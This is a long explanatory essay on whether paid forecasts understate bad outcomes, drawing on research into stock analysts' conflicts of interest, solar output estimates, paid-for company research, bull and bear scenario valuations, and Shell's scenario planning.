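# Do commercially funded forecasts underweight bad outcomes?

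## What counts as a bias toward good news

A commercially funded forecast is a prediction paid for by someone with a stake in its content. Investment banks publish profit forecasts for companies whose business they want. Developers of solar farms and toll roads commission estimates of output and traffic and show them to lenders. Oil companies publish outlooks for oil demand, and AI companies publish predictions about what their own systems will do and what harm they might cause. People have long suspected that funders prefer good news and that forecasters supply it. Researchers in accounting, energy finance and statistics have tested this many times, and their results conflict more than an outsider might expect.

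The payer may be the subject of the forecast, as when a couple selling a house pay a valuer to estimate what it will fetch. The payer may be the user, as when a fruit grower subscribes to a private weather service for frost warnings. Or the payer may be the forecaster's employer, as when a kitchen company's salesman tells a customer that the work will take three weeks. A firm's published forecasts about itself are also of this last kind. The incentives differ in each case. The grower loses a crop if a warning doesn't come, and so wants accuracy, perhaps with a few false alarms. The kitchen company gains from a short estimate, at least until the customer signs. Some users want more than information, such as a developer who commissions an output estimate chiefly to persuade a bank.

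Whether a forecast is good news depends on who it affects. A fall in the oil price hurts an oil producer and helps an airline. If a power plant produces a tenth less than planned, its owners may lose most of a year's profit while the bank still collects every payment. An AI company's prediction of very capable systems within a few years is good news for its investors and possibly bad news for the people whose work those systems would do. A downside scenario therefore has to be an outcome clearly worse than the central forecast for a named party, whether an investor, a lender or the public.

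### Three faults and how to measure them

People who call a forecast too rosy may mean that its central estimate was too high, that it gave a bad case too little probability, or that it omitted a bad case.

For the central estimate, bias is the average of forecast minus outcome over many forecasts, which statisticians call the mean signed error or forecast bias. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a very inaccurate forecaster can have a bias of zero. For this reason, *Security Analyst Independence* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2004), a review of research on stock analysts, treats accuracy separately and measures it by the size of the error, ignoring the sign. When the forecast is of something unwelcome, such as a cost, the optimistic error is the negative one.

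Probabilities need a different check, calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For a bad case, this means measuring the exceedance rate, or how often outcomes are worse than the bad-case threshold. In solar finance, as Project Finance's *Overestimation of solar output* explains, a project should have a 50% chance of doing at least as well as its P50 forecast, the base case, and a 99% chance of doing at least as well as its P99. Output should therefore fall below the P99 in one year out of 100, but kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment 2019* (2019) put the rate at 6.3% for real projects.

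A forecaster can get the average return right and still understate the probability of a bad outcome. For example, a project might have a 70% chance of returning 100, a 20% chance of returning 60, and a 10% chance of returning nothing, which gives an average return of 82. If a forecaster puts those probabilities at 56.5%, 42.5% and 1%, the average is still 82, so over many such projects the forecast bias is zero, even though total failure happens ten times as often as the forecaster said.

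When a forecast omits a bad case, there is no number to check for that case. Readers can still compare the published scenarios with what later happened and count how often the outcome was worse than the worst scenario. A single miss proves little, since no forecaster can list everything, and scenarios without probabilities imply nothing definite about how often outcomes should fall within their range. A forecaster's misses are harder to excuse if many outcomes are worse than the worst scenario and hardly any are better than the best. The count is impossible when a forecaster publishes only a base case, the single scenario presented as the expected one.

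### How an honest forecast can look too high

The same project shows why a positive forecast bias is weak evidence of dishonesty. Its most likely return (the mode) and its median return are both 100. An honest forecaster who knows the true odds and reports the most likely outcome will therefore say 100. Over 100 such projects, the forecast will be exactly right 70 times, too high by 40 in 20 cases and too high by 100 in 10. The errors add up to 1,800, so the forecasts will be 18 points too optimistic on average.

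Whether 100 was a good forecast depends on which statistic was requested. Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that the mean gives the lowest expected squared error, while the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. For the project above, a forecast of 82 has an average squared error of 996, against 1,320 for a forecast of 100, but its average absolute error is higher, at 25.2 against 18. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must either name the statistic wanted or disclose the scoring rule in advance, though few do. The Bank of England is a partial exception, since its Inflation Report gives the mean, median and mode together, as *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) notes.

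Gneiting also ran a simulation in which the ranking of forecasters depended on the error measure. A statistician who knew the true mean of a volatile asset price each day competed with an optimist who always predicted 5 and a pessimist who always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician won easily on squared error, the pessimist won narrowly on absolute error, and the optimist won on relative error (the miss as a share of the forecast). In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, the most common measure was absolute percentage error, the miss as a share of the outcome. A forecaster can do better on that measure by guessing below the median, so a company that judges its sales forecasters this way gives them a reason to forecast low.

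Forecasts can also come out too high without anyone choosing a statistic. *Why Nominal is not P50* (Chaudhari, Campanelli and Juarez, 2026) describes how solar engineers feed a typical weather year and the equipment makers' data sheets into a model, then treat the single figure it produces as the P50. This can lead to an error that the writer Sam Savage calls the flaw of averages. For example, if a plant can deliver at most 100 units, and there is enough sunshine for 80 in half of all years and 120 in the other half, a model given the average sunshine will predict 100, but the plant will average 90. The error also affects the estimate for bad years, because financiers commonly calculate the P90 (the level that output should exceed with 90% probability) as P50 × (1 − 1.282σ), where σ combines the various uncertainties as a fraction of output. If the P50 is 10% too high, the P90 will be too,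 even if σ was estimated carefully.

Company profits are the best-studied example of lopsided outcomes. A healthy firm tends to beat expectations slightly, but a firm in trouble can miss them by a lot in a single quarter. In 2003 the accounting researchers Gu and Wu argued that analysts who try to minimise their absolute error will forecast the median, which lies above the mean, and so will look optimistic. They found that analysts' errors varied with skewness, the statistical term for this lopsidedness.

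Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, showed that a small number of extreme misses can make forecasts look optimistic on average. In 33,548 quarterly observations from 1985 to 1998, analysts' forecasts exceeded reported earnings by an average of 0.126% of the share price. Yet the median error was zero, and earnings came in above the forecast more often (48% of cases) than below it (40%). Removing roughly the worst 3% of cases brought the average close to zero. These extreme misses tended to coincide with large negative accruals, the bookkeeping entries that separate reported profit from cash received. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from how companies reported their earnings, which analysts could not fully foresee.

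Later, broader data show the same pattern. CXO Advisory's *Financial Analysts 25% Optimistic?* summarises a 2016 paper by Andrew Stotz on 7,434 companies in 70 countries. Earnings forecasts made a year ahead were 25.3% too high on average but only 3.3% too high at the median, and the median error for American companies was 0.0%. Nearly all the error came from companies whose earnings fell.

It would be a mistake, though, to treat the worst cases as noise and discard them. They are exactly where a forecaster who neglects bad outcomes would go wrong, and Abarbanell and Lehavy themselves warn against assuming that incentives play no part in them. Annual forecasts are also harder to excuse by skewness. Francis and colleagues examined 940,014 forecasts of current-year earnings from 1980 to 2002 and found 68.8% of them too high; among those less than 90 days old the share was 60.7%. An honest median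 should be too high about half the time. (Part of the gap may come from definitions, since analysts often leave out one-off charges that remain in the reported earnings Francis and colleagues used.)

The skewness explanation has also been tested directly. Basu and Markov (2004), in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, supported the idea that analysts minimise absolute error by showing that the evidence that they neglect public information almost disappeared under that assumption. Clatworthy, Peel and Pope (2005), in *Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?*, tested this idea against the alternative that analysts are penalised more for guessing too low than for guessing too high. If analysts minimise absolute error, they report medians, and their bias should depend on how skewed a company's results are but not on how widely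 those results vary. If the penalties are unequal, analysts should shade their forecasts upward, and do so more when the outcome is more uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, such an analyst's best forecast is the mean plus (α/2)σ², where σ² is the variance of the forecast error and α describes how unequal the penalties are.

In 79,653 company-quarters, variance explained the errors better than skewness did. When both were in the equation, the effect of skewness changed sign and was at best marginally significant. This result slightly favours the explanation based on unequal penalties, which might arise because analysts need to stay on good terms with managers. But variance and skewness correlate at −0.87, so their effects are very hard to separate, and variance alone accounted for less than 3% of the variation in errors. Skewness probably explains some of the apparent optimism,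 but how much is still disputed.

### What a count of bad years can prove

Exceedance rates are hard to test because the events they count are rare. Over 50 project-years, such as 10 solar farms for five years, output should fall below a 1-in-100-year threshold 0.5 times on average. If the project-years are independent, the probability of five or more such events is about 0.00015, or roughly 1 in 7,000, so five would be good reason to reject the threshold. Smaller counts are much weaker evidence, since two or more events would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Seeing no events is also weak evidence that the threshold is right. If the true rate were 3%, three times the stated one, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none.

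But project-years are seldom independent. A summer of wildfire smoke reduces output at every solar farm in a region, and a recession hurts most borrowers at once. In the extreme case, where all 10 farms always have their bad years together, the 50 project-years amount to five independent observations. One bad year then produces 10 events, and the probability of seeing five or more rises from 0.00015 to about 0.05, which makes that result much weaker evidence of bias.

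Bank supervisors have struggled with this problem for more than two decades, because someone has to check the default probabilities that banks must estimate for their borrowers. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, judged the standard test unsuitable for loans and derived two replacements that allow for dependence. But the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warned in 2005, in a passage quoted in *Validation of Default Probabilities*, that tests which assume independence will fail even sound rating systems, while tests which allow for correlation will catch only fairly obvious errors. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, adjusts the test both for borrowers who default together and for bad years that follow one another. For anyone checking forecasts, 10 farms over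 20 years are therefore far better evidence than 100 farms over two years.

### Why error alone does not convict the payer

Even if a large set of paid forecasts is too high after allowing for skewness and dependence, the payer's influence is only one possible cause. In the data that CXO Advisory summarises, analysts' forecasts were 7.4% too high on average for 2004 and 53.1% too high for 2008. Analysts' conflicts of interest surely didn't grow sevenfold in those four years, but there was a financial crisis, which forecasters with no stake in the matter also missed.

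A study needs paid and unpaid forecasters who judge the same target at the same time to isolate the effect of payment, so that surprises affect both groups equally. Research on stock analysts comes close. Francis and colleagues describe studies that compare affiliated analysts, whose employers have investment-banking or underwriting ties to a company, with unaffiliated analysts who follow the same company. If both groups' forecasts are too high by the same amount, the ties are an unlikely cause.

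Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts may understate the overall effect of payment, because unaffiliated analysts also draw a salary, often from a broker that earns commissions when clients trade. Affiliated analysts may also know the company better, and their better information could mask a bias. Nor does a difference between the groups show how it arose. Analysts prefer to follow companies they think well of, and a company can choose a bank whose analyst already likes its prospects. Because of this self-selection, the average paid forecast can be too high even if the money changed nobody's mind, since the people with unfavourable forecasts were never hired, dropped out or kept quiet. To tell selection from pressure, a researcher has to know what the same forecaster predicted before and after the payment.

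## Stock analysts and the companies their employers serve

Researchers have tested the payer's influence more thoroughly on stock analysts than on any other forecasters, since affiliated and unaffiliated analysts often follow the same company. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker, which sends the research to investors in the hope that they will trade through it. (Buy-side analysts work for fund managers, who keep the research to themselves.)

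An analyst forecasts a company's earnings for the next quarter and the next year or two, and its long-term growth over about three to five years. The analyst also sets a price target, which is an estimate of the share price in 12 months, and uses these forecasts to make a recommendation, often on a five-step scale from strong buy to strong sell. These forecasts rarely include the probability of a bad outcome, so most studies test only whether the central estimate is too high. Recommendations come closest to a judgement about bad outcomes, since an analyst who expects the shares to do badly ought to recommend selling them.

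### How banks and brokers pay for research

Investors have seldom paid directly for stock analysts' research. Banks and brokers have financed it mainly from commissions on their clients' trades and from underwriting fees, which they earn by selling a company's new shares or bonds to investors. Analysts also depend on access to the managers of the companies they follow. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, note that managers often complain about low ratings and have "frozen out" analysts who issued them.

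*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts in the 1990s who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. In 1992, the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

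Reputation, however, gave analysts a reason to be accurate. Research directors based pay partly on an annual magazine poll in which more than 750 money managers and institutions ranked the analysts in each industry. But only two of the poll's four criteria, stock picking and earnings estimates, had much to do with accuracy. The other two were written reports and overall service.

### Underwriters and the companies they took public

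When a company first sells shares to the public, the lead underwriter sets the price and finds the buyers, and its analyst usually covers the company afterwards. Michaely and Womack studied 391 American offerings from 1990 and 1991, comparing the recommendations that lead underwriters' analysts issued over the following year with those from analysts at all other firms. American rules barred underwriters from commenting on the company for the first 25 days, and other analysts typically waited too, so both groups began issuing recommendations at about the same time.

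In the first two months, the underwriters' analysts issued 75 buy recommendations and analysts at other brokers issued 50. Over the full year the totals were much closer, at 112 and 102. Each company has one lead underwriter and many other brokers who could recommend it, so even equal totals would mean that underwriters were much more likely than other brokers to recommend buying. Only three of the 360 recommendations and changes of rating in the sample were sells, and none of those came from an underwriter.

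In the 30 trading days before a buy recommendation, shares recommended by their underwriters had lagged companies of similar size by 1.6% on average, while those recommended by other analysts had outperformed such companies by 4.1%. Michaely and Womack took this as a sign that underwriters were trying to prop up offerings that were doing badly.

Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice, but not by enough. Over the three days around a recommendation, shares rose by 2.7% if it came from the underwriter and 4.4% if it came from someone else, a marginally significant difference. After a year, the underwriters' picks were 5.3% behind companies of similar size and the other analysts' picks were 13.1% ahead, a gap of 18.4 percentage points.

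The study is better known for a larger gap, measured over the two years from the offering. The 63 companies recommended only by their underwriter did 63 points worse on average than the 44 recommended only by other analysts, and the medians differed by 75 points. But this comparison overstates the cost of taking the underwriter's advice, because it includes price changes from before the recommendation, and companies whose shares had already risen were more likely to get a buy rating from other analysts. The 18-point gap is measured from the recommendation, so it avoids this problem.

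An underwriter examines a company closely before the offering, so its analyst may know things that outsiders don't. Underwriters' recommendations still did worse than other analysts', when they should have done better if this information mattered most. But the banks with the most offerings may have had weaker analysts. Michaely and Womack therefore took 14 underwriters and, within each bank, compared its recommendations of companies it had taken public with its recommendations of companies other banks had taken public. The bank's general skill affects both groups, while inside knowledge should help only with its own clients.

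At 12 of the 14 banks, the non-clients did better over the following year. If underwriting ties made no difference and the banks' results were independent, non-clients would do better at 12 or more banks about 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence against the superior-information theory, at least for new share offerings in those two years.

### Favours, sincere enthusiasm and selection

The comparison within banks doesn't show that anyone was insincere, since companies may have chosen the banks that already valued them most highly. Bankers who have worked on an offering may also come to see it as special and ignore how such offerings usually turn out. About half of the underwriters' recommendations were for shares that had fallen by more than 20% since the offering day. This could mean that analysts were trying to help a client, or that they were still judging the shares by their original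 price.

Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals the question, and 26 replied. Twenty-three thought a conflict of interest was the better explanation, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The opinions of people in the business are weak evidence of what the analysts were thinking.

According to Malmendier and Shanthikumar, McNichols and O'Brien argued in 1997 that self-selection also affects which analysts cover a company. Suppose a share is worth 100 and five analysts honestly value it at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If the two with the lowest estimates decide not to cover it, the average published estimate is 110, which misleads investors as much as if pressure on the analysts had produced it.

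Mark Bradshaw, Scott Richardson and Richard Sloan studied 25 years of analysts' reports. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, they found that price targets were on average 80% too high for companies issuing securities and 20% too high for companies buying them back. Richardson said the amount of new securities mattered more than whether the analyst's employer had ties to the company. One possible reason is that banks without ties hoped to underwrite the next deal, which would have influenced their analysts too.

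The pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Companies like to sell shares when investors overvalue them, and the study found that share prices typically peaked in the years when companies raised money. An analyst who merely shared investors' enthusiasm would therefore have been most wrong about these companies. But this doesn't easily explain why, as the study also found, analysts exaggerated the prospects that mattered to each kind of buyer. For companies issuing debt, they were most over-optimistic about near-term earnings, which reassure lenders, and for companies issuing shares, about long-term growth and the share price.

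Trading commissions give analysts a reason to be optimistic about every company, including those that will never hire their bank. Any investor can act on good news by buying, but only those who already own the shares can easily act on bad news, because selling borrowed shares is costly and many funds can do little of it. Lourie and Shanthikumar measured this effect using 2011–2015 trading records from 18 large brokerages. When an analyst's forecast moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism, the brokerage's share of trading in that stock rose by about 1% of its usual level. The same percentile move in the forecast's accuracy raised that share by 1.3%, and in the analyst's accuracy the year before, it raised the share by 2.1%.

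Commissions thus rewarded accuracy at least as well as optimism, but optimism takes much less work. Analysts whose optimistic forecasts had attracted more trading became more optimistic the following year. Lourie and Shanthikumar found no such adjustment for accuracy. They also found that analysts who generated little trading were more likely to end up at a smaller or less prestigious firm. The study is better evidence of pressure than a simple comparison of two groups, because it follows the same analysts over time and shows them responding to what had brought in trading.

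### Why the bias depends on the product

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found, in American data running to 2008, that affiliated analysts rated companies buy or strong buy 63% of the time, against 54% for unaffiliated analysts, and waited about 36 days longer before changing such a rating. But their forecasts of annual earnings were no more optimistic than other analysts' and, if anything, slightly less so, and they revised those forecasts just as promptly. If affiliated analysts were simply too fond of their employers' clients, their earnings forecasts should have been too favourable as well.

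An analyst who wants to please a company's managers will give it a generous rating and a cautious earnings forecast. A buy rating supports the share price, but a high forecast sets a target that the company may miss, and investors punish companies that miss. Managers therefore tend to guide analysts toward lower forecasts as the results date approaches.

Investors' habits reinforced this incentive. Judging by the size of their trades, large investors allowed for the bias in recommendations, while small investors took them at face value. Large investors also bought when an earnings forecast rose and sold when it fell, whereas small investors tended to buy after any new forecast, even a lower one. An inflated recommendation therefore brought in small buyers with little harm to the analyst's standing among large ones. An inflated earnings forecast would have gained the analyst little and annoyed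 the clients who mattered most.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar then looked at analysts who issued a recommendation and an earnings forecast for the same company on the same day. An analyst who is sincerely optimistic about a company should be above the consensus on both. Among unaffiliated analysts, more optimistic recommendations came with slightly more optimistic forecasts, though the link was not statistically significant. Among affiliated analysts, the most optimistic recommendations came with significantly lower forecasts. An honest analyst can like a company's long-term prospects while expecting a poor year, but it is hard to see why that combination should be more common among analysts whose employers had underwritten the company's shares.

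They also used the gap between the two products to identify analysts who were distorting their advice, and concluded that more than half did so. That count may be too high, because the difference between two noisy measures will be positive for many honest analysts. The persistence of the behaviour is stronger evidence. An analyst who had shown the pattern for a stock had a 62% chance of showing it again the next time, compared with 49% for one who hadn't.

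The most important evidence against a general bias comes from near-term earnings forecasts, but a study of these alone could entirely miss analysts' favouritism towards companies their employers serve. In *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, Agrawal and Chen (2012) examined more than 170,000 quarterly earnings forecasts that about 3,000 analysts made between 1994 and 2003. They measured each analyst's conflict of interest by the shares of the employer's revenue that came from investment banking and from trading commissions. One analyst's forecast can hardly change those shares, so this evidence doesn't depend on companies choosing banks with favourable analysts.

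Neither share was measurably related to the bias or accuracy of the quarterly forecasts, even for technology companies and during the boom of the late 1990s, when one would expect the conflicts to have been worst. The median forecast was too low by about 1.3 cents for a $50 stock. The measure is imprecise, since a bank may earn a lot from underwriting and still have no prospect of business with a particular company. But the sample is very large, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that money distorts everything an analyst writes.

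Agrawal and Chen did find an effect in long-term growth forecasts. Predicted annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher when the employer's dependence on commissions was at the upper quartile rather than the lower. The median forecast was 16%, so after five years the extra growth would make predicted earnings about 3.5% higher. The link was significant only for technology companies. Agrawal and Chen suggest that reputation explains the difference from quarterly forecasts, because a bad quarterly forecast is exposed within months, when the company reports its results, whereas few people check a five-year forecast. They also point out that long-term growth affects a share's value more, so inflating it is more useful.

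Recommendations are also hard to score, and *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, by the same authors (Agrawal and Chen, 2008), found a bias in them. Analysts at firms with greater conflicts of interest gave more favourable ratings. But investors seem to have allowed for this, and rating changes by more conflicted analysts performed no worse over the following year than those by other analysts. The investors Michaely and Womack studied did lose money, perhaps because they were buying newly listed companies, about which little else was known.

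Later work has found similar differences between analysts' products. *Strategic Distortions in Analyst Target Prices* reports that price targets, though not earnings estimates, were more biased for companies with many short-term investors such as hedge funds, which took advantage of the inflated share prices to sell. Here the pressure came from users of the research. *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul) found that recommendations became more optimistic and earnings forecasts easier to beat after new EU rules changed how fund managers pay for research.

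Independent analysts work for firms with no investment bank. *Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value* (2017) covers more than 61,000 price targets from 2010 to 2015 and finds that independent analysts set less optimistic targets than those at investment banks, apparently because their long-term growth forecasts were lower. But their earnings forecasts were less accurate, which may reflect smaller budgets or poorer access to information. Research can also be poor when its funder has no stake in the conclusions. In *Independent analyst research*, Buslepp, Casey and Huston (2024) found that the independent research funded by a 2003 legal settlement with Wall Street banks was worse than the same firms' other research, especially toward the end, when no more funding was expected.

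### How much of the optimism comes from underwriting

American regulators tried to separate research from investment banking in the early 2000s. *Gender composition and conflicts of interest in the financial industry* (Charalambous, Duboisee De Ricquebourg and colleagues, 2025) covers 63,754 price targets that analysts at 364 brokerages issued after these reforms, between 2004 and 2014. On average, the targets implied that share prices would rise by 21% in 12 months, while the average annual rise over the period was about 10%.

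Affiliated analysts, whose employers had led a share issue for the company within the previous two years, predicted that its share price would rise 22.7%, while unaffiliated analysts predicted 21.3%. The difference of 1.4 points is statistically significant but small compared with the overall error, since the targets as a whole were about 11 points too high. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often the share price reached the target at some point in the following year.

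Most of the excess was therefore common to analysts with and without a current underwriting tie. Commissions, the wish for access to managers and hopes of future underwriting could all have contributed, as could selection and plain misjudgement. Skewness does not explain the excess well. Share prices, unlike company earnings, occasionally make very large gains, so an honest forecast of the median return would usually be below the average.

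Analysts still faced some pressure from the banking side after the reforms. Charalambous and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of analysts said their success in generating underwriting business or commissions influenced their pay. One analyst told the survey researchers that colleagues were still "very, very reluctant" to upset the investment bankers.

The study's main finding is that analysts at brokerages with a higher proportion of women set lower targets, and that this holds for male analysts too. Among affiliated analysts, optimism was lower by 4% to 12% of its average level when the proportion of women was 7.7 percentage points higher. Optimism also fell among analysts who kept their jobs through a merger that raised the proportion of women among their colleagues. This suggests that a firm's culture affects how analysts respond to the same incentives, although mergers change many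 other things.

### Research that companies buy about themselves

Many small companies have no sell-side analyst because their shares trade too little to earn a broker much commission. Some pay a research firm to cover them and publish the reports free of charge. These companies are paying for forecasts about themselves, so one might expect those forecasts to be the most biased.

In *Research for sale*, Kirk (2011) identified more than 500 listed American companies that had bought coverage since 1999. These companies tended to have uncertain prospects, and investors tended to know little about them. Share prices moved when the reports came out. After coverage began, institutional investors bought more of the shares and more sell-side analysts started to follow the companies. Investors evidently found the reports informative, but that doesn't rule out bias.

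Billings, Buslepp and Huston (2014), in *Worth the hype*, tested for bias by matching 247 paid-for reports with sell-side reports on companies of similar size, age, earnings volatility and other characteristics. They found no significant bias in the paid-for earnings forecasts one or two years ahead, and no significant difference from the matched sell-side forecasts. The two-year paid-for forecasts were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The shares that the paid-for analysts recommended also beat the market on average over the following year. Buslepp had expected the paid-for research to be "garbage", he says in Accounting Today's *Research Compares Paid-for Stock Analysts with Auditors*.

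The contracts may explain this result. According to Accounting Today, the more independent research firms tend to require a lump sum in cash upfront. The client cannot block an unfavourable report or end the coverage early. It may check a draft for factual errors, but the draft omits the forecasts and the recommendation. Some firms also forbid their analysts to own or trade the client's shares. The client therefore has no payment left to withhold and sees the forecast too late to argue with it. By contrast, a sell-side analyst's employer may always be hoping for another deal with the company the analyst covers.

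Kirk's results are consistent with this, since they were strongest for the research firm whose policies limited conflicts of interest, though that is only one firm. The terms don't remove the incentive entirely, because the client still decides whether to renew, and a firm that depends on client fees has some reason to keep its clients happy. *When Paying Companies Talk, Do Investors Listen?* (Yoo, 2024) gives the example of Edison Investment Research, whose standard fee was £60,000 a year, paid in advance.

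The ratings in these studies are also much more favourable than those in the market as a whole, where Yoo reports that 46.5% were buy or strong buy, compared with 87.9% in Kirk's sample and 83% in Billings and colleagues' sample. Selection could account for much of this, since a company that expects a bad rating has little reason to commission a report. And 247 reports are too few to rule out a modest bias in the earnings forecasts.

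Yoo studied 415 American companies that began paying for coverage between 2000 and 2022 and found that unusual trading in response to their quarterly results declined after they started paying. Yoo argues that paying for research made investors trust the company's own figures less. The decline was larger at companies that hired less reputable research firms or lower-quality auditors, and it disappeared after the first year.

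## Whether drawing up a bad case changes the forecast

A price target can be too high because the analyst never worked out what might go wrong, or because the analyst did but gave it too little weight. Most analysts publish a single target, so their readers can't tell which happened. In January 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley began requiring its analysts to publish three valuations of each share, so readers of its research can check. The base case, which the analyst thinks most likely, is in effect the price target. The bull and bear cases are what the share would be worth if events went clearly better or worse than that, for example if a new product sold unusually well or a recession began.

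Morgan Stanley had commercial reasons for doing this. Chen, Li and Yang (2025), in *Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness*, trace the system to the bank's European research department in 2003, soon after the dot-com crash, when regulators were examining Wall Street research. The bank wanted its research to stand out from its competitors', and it linked analysts' pay to their use of the system. Weyns and Hurewitz (2011), in *Morgan Stanley's Risk-Reward Views*, complain that too many analysts still try to show conviction with single-point estimates and "table pounding".

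### The width of the range and its position

The spread measures how much risk an analyst sees in a share. It is the difference between the bull and bear cases, divided by their midpoint. *Looking under the hood* (Bochkay and Joos, 2017) gives an example with a bull case of 190 and a bear case of 95, so the spread is 95 ÷ 142.5, or 0.67.

*Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty* (Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2016) examined Morgan Stanley's reports on American companies from 2007 to 2010. Analysts gave wider spreads to companies with riskier businesses. Wider spreads also predicted larger misses in either direction and larger changes in the company's business. The spreads became better predictors after the financial crisis, when analysts paid more attention to how exposed each company was to the wider economy. The analysts evidently had a fair idea of which shares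 were risky, but their base cases remained too optimistic throughout the period, as Joos acknowledges in INSEAD Knowledge's *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*.

In a slightly later set of 4,336 reports, from 2007 to 2012, Bochkay and Joos found an average spread of 0.69 and an average predicted return of 15.5%, with the base case 55% of the way from the bear case to the bull case. For a share trading at 100, a report with exactly these averages would have a bear case of 73, a base case of 115.5 and a bull case of 150.

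The midpoint of that range is almost 112, so an analyst who lowered the target to the midpoint would still be predicting a gain of nearly 12%. About three-quarters of the predicted return therefore came from the position of the whole range. Bochkay and Joos describe the 2016 study as finding bias in the price targets but not in the estimates of risk, which concern the range's width. If a range has the right width but sits 10 points too high, the bear case is also 10 points too high.

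### Tilt

Analysts also choose where to put the target within their own range. Researchers call this the tilt:

tilt = (base − bear) ÷ (bull − bear)

A tilt of 0.5 puts the target halfway between the bear and bull cases, and a tilt close to 1 puts it near the bull case. Suppose two shares each trade at 100 and have a target of 115, a gain of 15%. The first has a bear case of 75 and a bull case of 155, so its tilt is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. The second has a bear case of 55 and a bull case of 135, so its tilt is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. But the midpoint of the second range is 95, so an analyst who gave the two cases equal weight would have forecast a 5% loss.

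In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Piotroski and Joos (2015) found that among shares analysts expected to rise, those with targets tilted toward the bull case fell further short of their targets and earned lower returns, even when the targets implied the same gain. When analysts expected a share to fall, the tilt predicted neither outcome.

An honest analyst who reports the most likely value could produce the same pattern if the bear case is severe but improbable. In 2015 Piotroski and Joos could not separate this explanation from optimism, though their later tests favoured optimism. In the earlier study, Joos and colleagues found that lopsided ranges predicted lopsided errors, which suggests the analysts knew something about unequal risks. But lopsidedness was unrelated to later changes in the companies' businesses, so part of it probably came from something other than the companies'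 prospects.

Chen and colleagues turned the three cases into probabilities, using 22,162 reports from 2007 to 2016. They assumed that a share would end the year at either its bull or its bear value, and calculated the probability of the bull case that would make the target the weighted average of the two. This probability equals the tilt, so an analyst with a tilt of 0.75 is treating the bear case as a 25% chance.

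On this assumption, the analysts expected an average variance in yearly returns of 0.178 (a standard deviation of about 42%), close to the 0.186 (about 43%) that followed. The match is less impressive if analysts meant the two cases as outer limits, because they would then have expected less variation than the model assumes. The assumption also implies that the bear case is fairly mild. With a tilt near 0.5, the bear case is about one standard deviation below the middle of the range, so if returns follow a bell curve, about one outcome in six will be worse. If the whole range is too high, more outcomes will be worse than the bear case.

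The bear cases nevertheless contained useful information. Chen and colleagues looked at falls of more than 20% over the following year. They gave each report the implied probability of its bear case if that case was at least that bad, and zero otherwise. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure went with a 4.4-percentage-point increase in the chance of such a fall. Investors could have learned most of this from the options market, but the increase was still 1.2 points after the researchers allowed for option prices and other known predictors.

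### Does the exercise improve the target?

Joos writes in INSEAD Knowledge that thinking in scenarios reduces optimistic bias. The Morgan Stanley reports can't show this by themselves, because the bank introduced the rule for all its analysts at once, and the bias was still there afterwards. A proper test would compare them with similar reports that lack the extra cases.

In *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?*, Hashim and Strong made this comparison with 7,692 reports from 55 brokers in 2008 and 2009. They considered two possible effects of drawing up bull and bear cases. It might force analysts to examine their assumptions, or it might help them defend an inflated target, since they could later point out that the price had stayed within the range. Analysts whose employers had recently underwritten the company's shares or bonds were more likely to include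 the extra cases, which fits the second possibility.

The accuracy results suggest that including bull and bear cases improves forecasts. Analysts who included the cases in only some of their reports had smaller errors in those reports, by 24.0 percentage points as a share of the current price. Other analysts' errors were also 12.4 points smaller for the same companies, so part of the difference arose because those companies were easier to predict. The remaining 11.6 points are the estimated benefit of including the cases. The average error in reports with the cases was 48.9%, and it would have been about 60.5% without them.

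This is a large improvement, but Hashim and Strong measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so the targets may have become more accurate without becoming less optimistic. The analysts also chose when to include the cases. Even at Morgan Stanley, which produced three-quarters of the reports that had them, some reports left them out despite the rule requiring them. If analysts included the cases when they felt surest of their information, better information could explain some of the improvement. The benefit was only 3.3 points in an alternative statistical model.

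### Scenario planning inside companies

Companies also commission forecasts for their own use, which management researchers call corporate foresight. A company that misjudges its future bears the loss itself, so it has good reason to take bad cases seriously. But the managers who commission these forecasts often have plans and careers that depend on a particular future.

The best-known method is scenario planning, which the oil company Shell developed in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in a 1985 article, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*. Planners start with the decisions at stake, which for Shell included investments in oilfields, tankers and refineries that would last for decades. They then separate what is almost certain to happen from what is uncertain. Shell's planners took it as settled that demand for oil would keep growing and that the West would need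 more of it from the Middle East. They also saw that the countries with the largest reserves could not usefully spend much more money, and so had little reason to keep raising production. They were uncertain what those countries would do, and when.

The planners next combine the uncertainties into a few consistent stories. In Shell's case, oil might stay cheap and plentiful, or a sudden shortage might make it much more expensive. Finally, they work out how each story would affect the company's plans and choose early signs to watch for. They usually don't assign probabilities to the stories.

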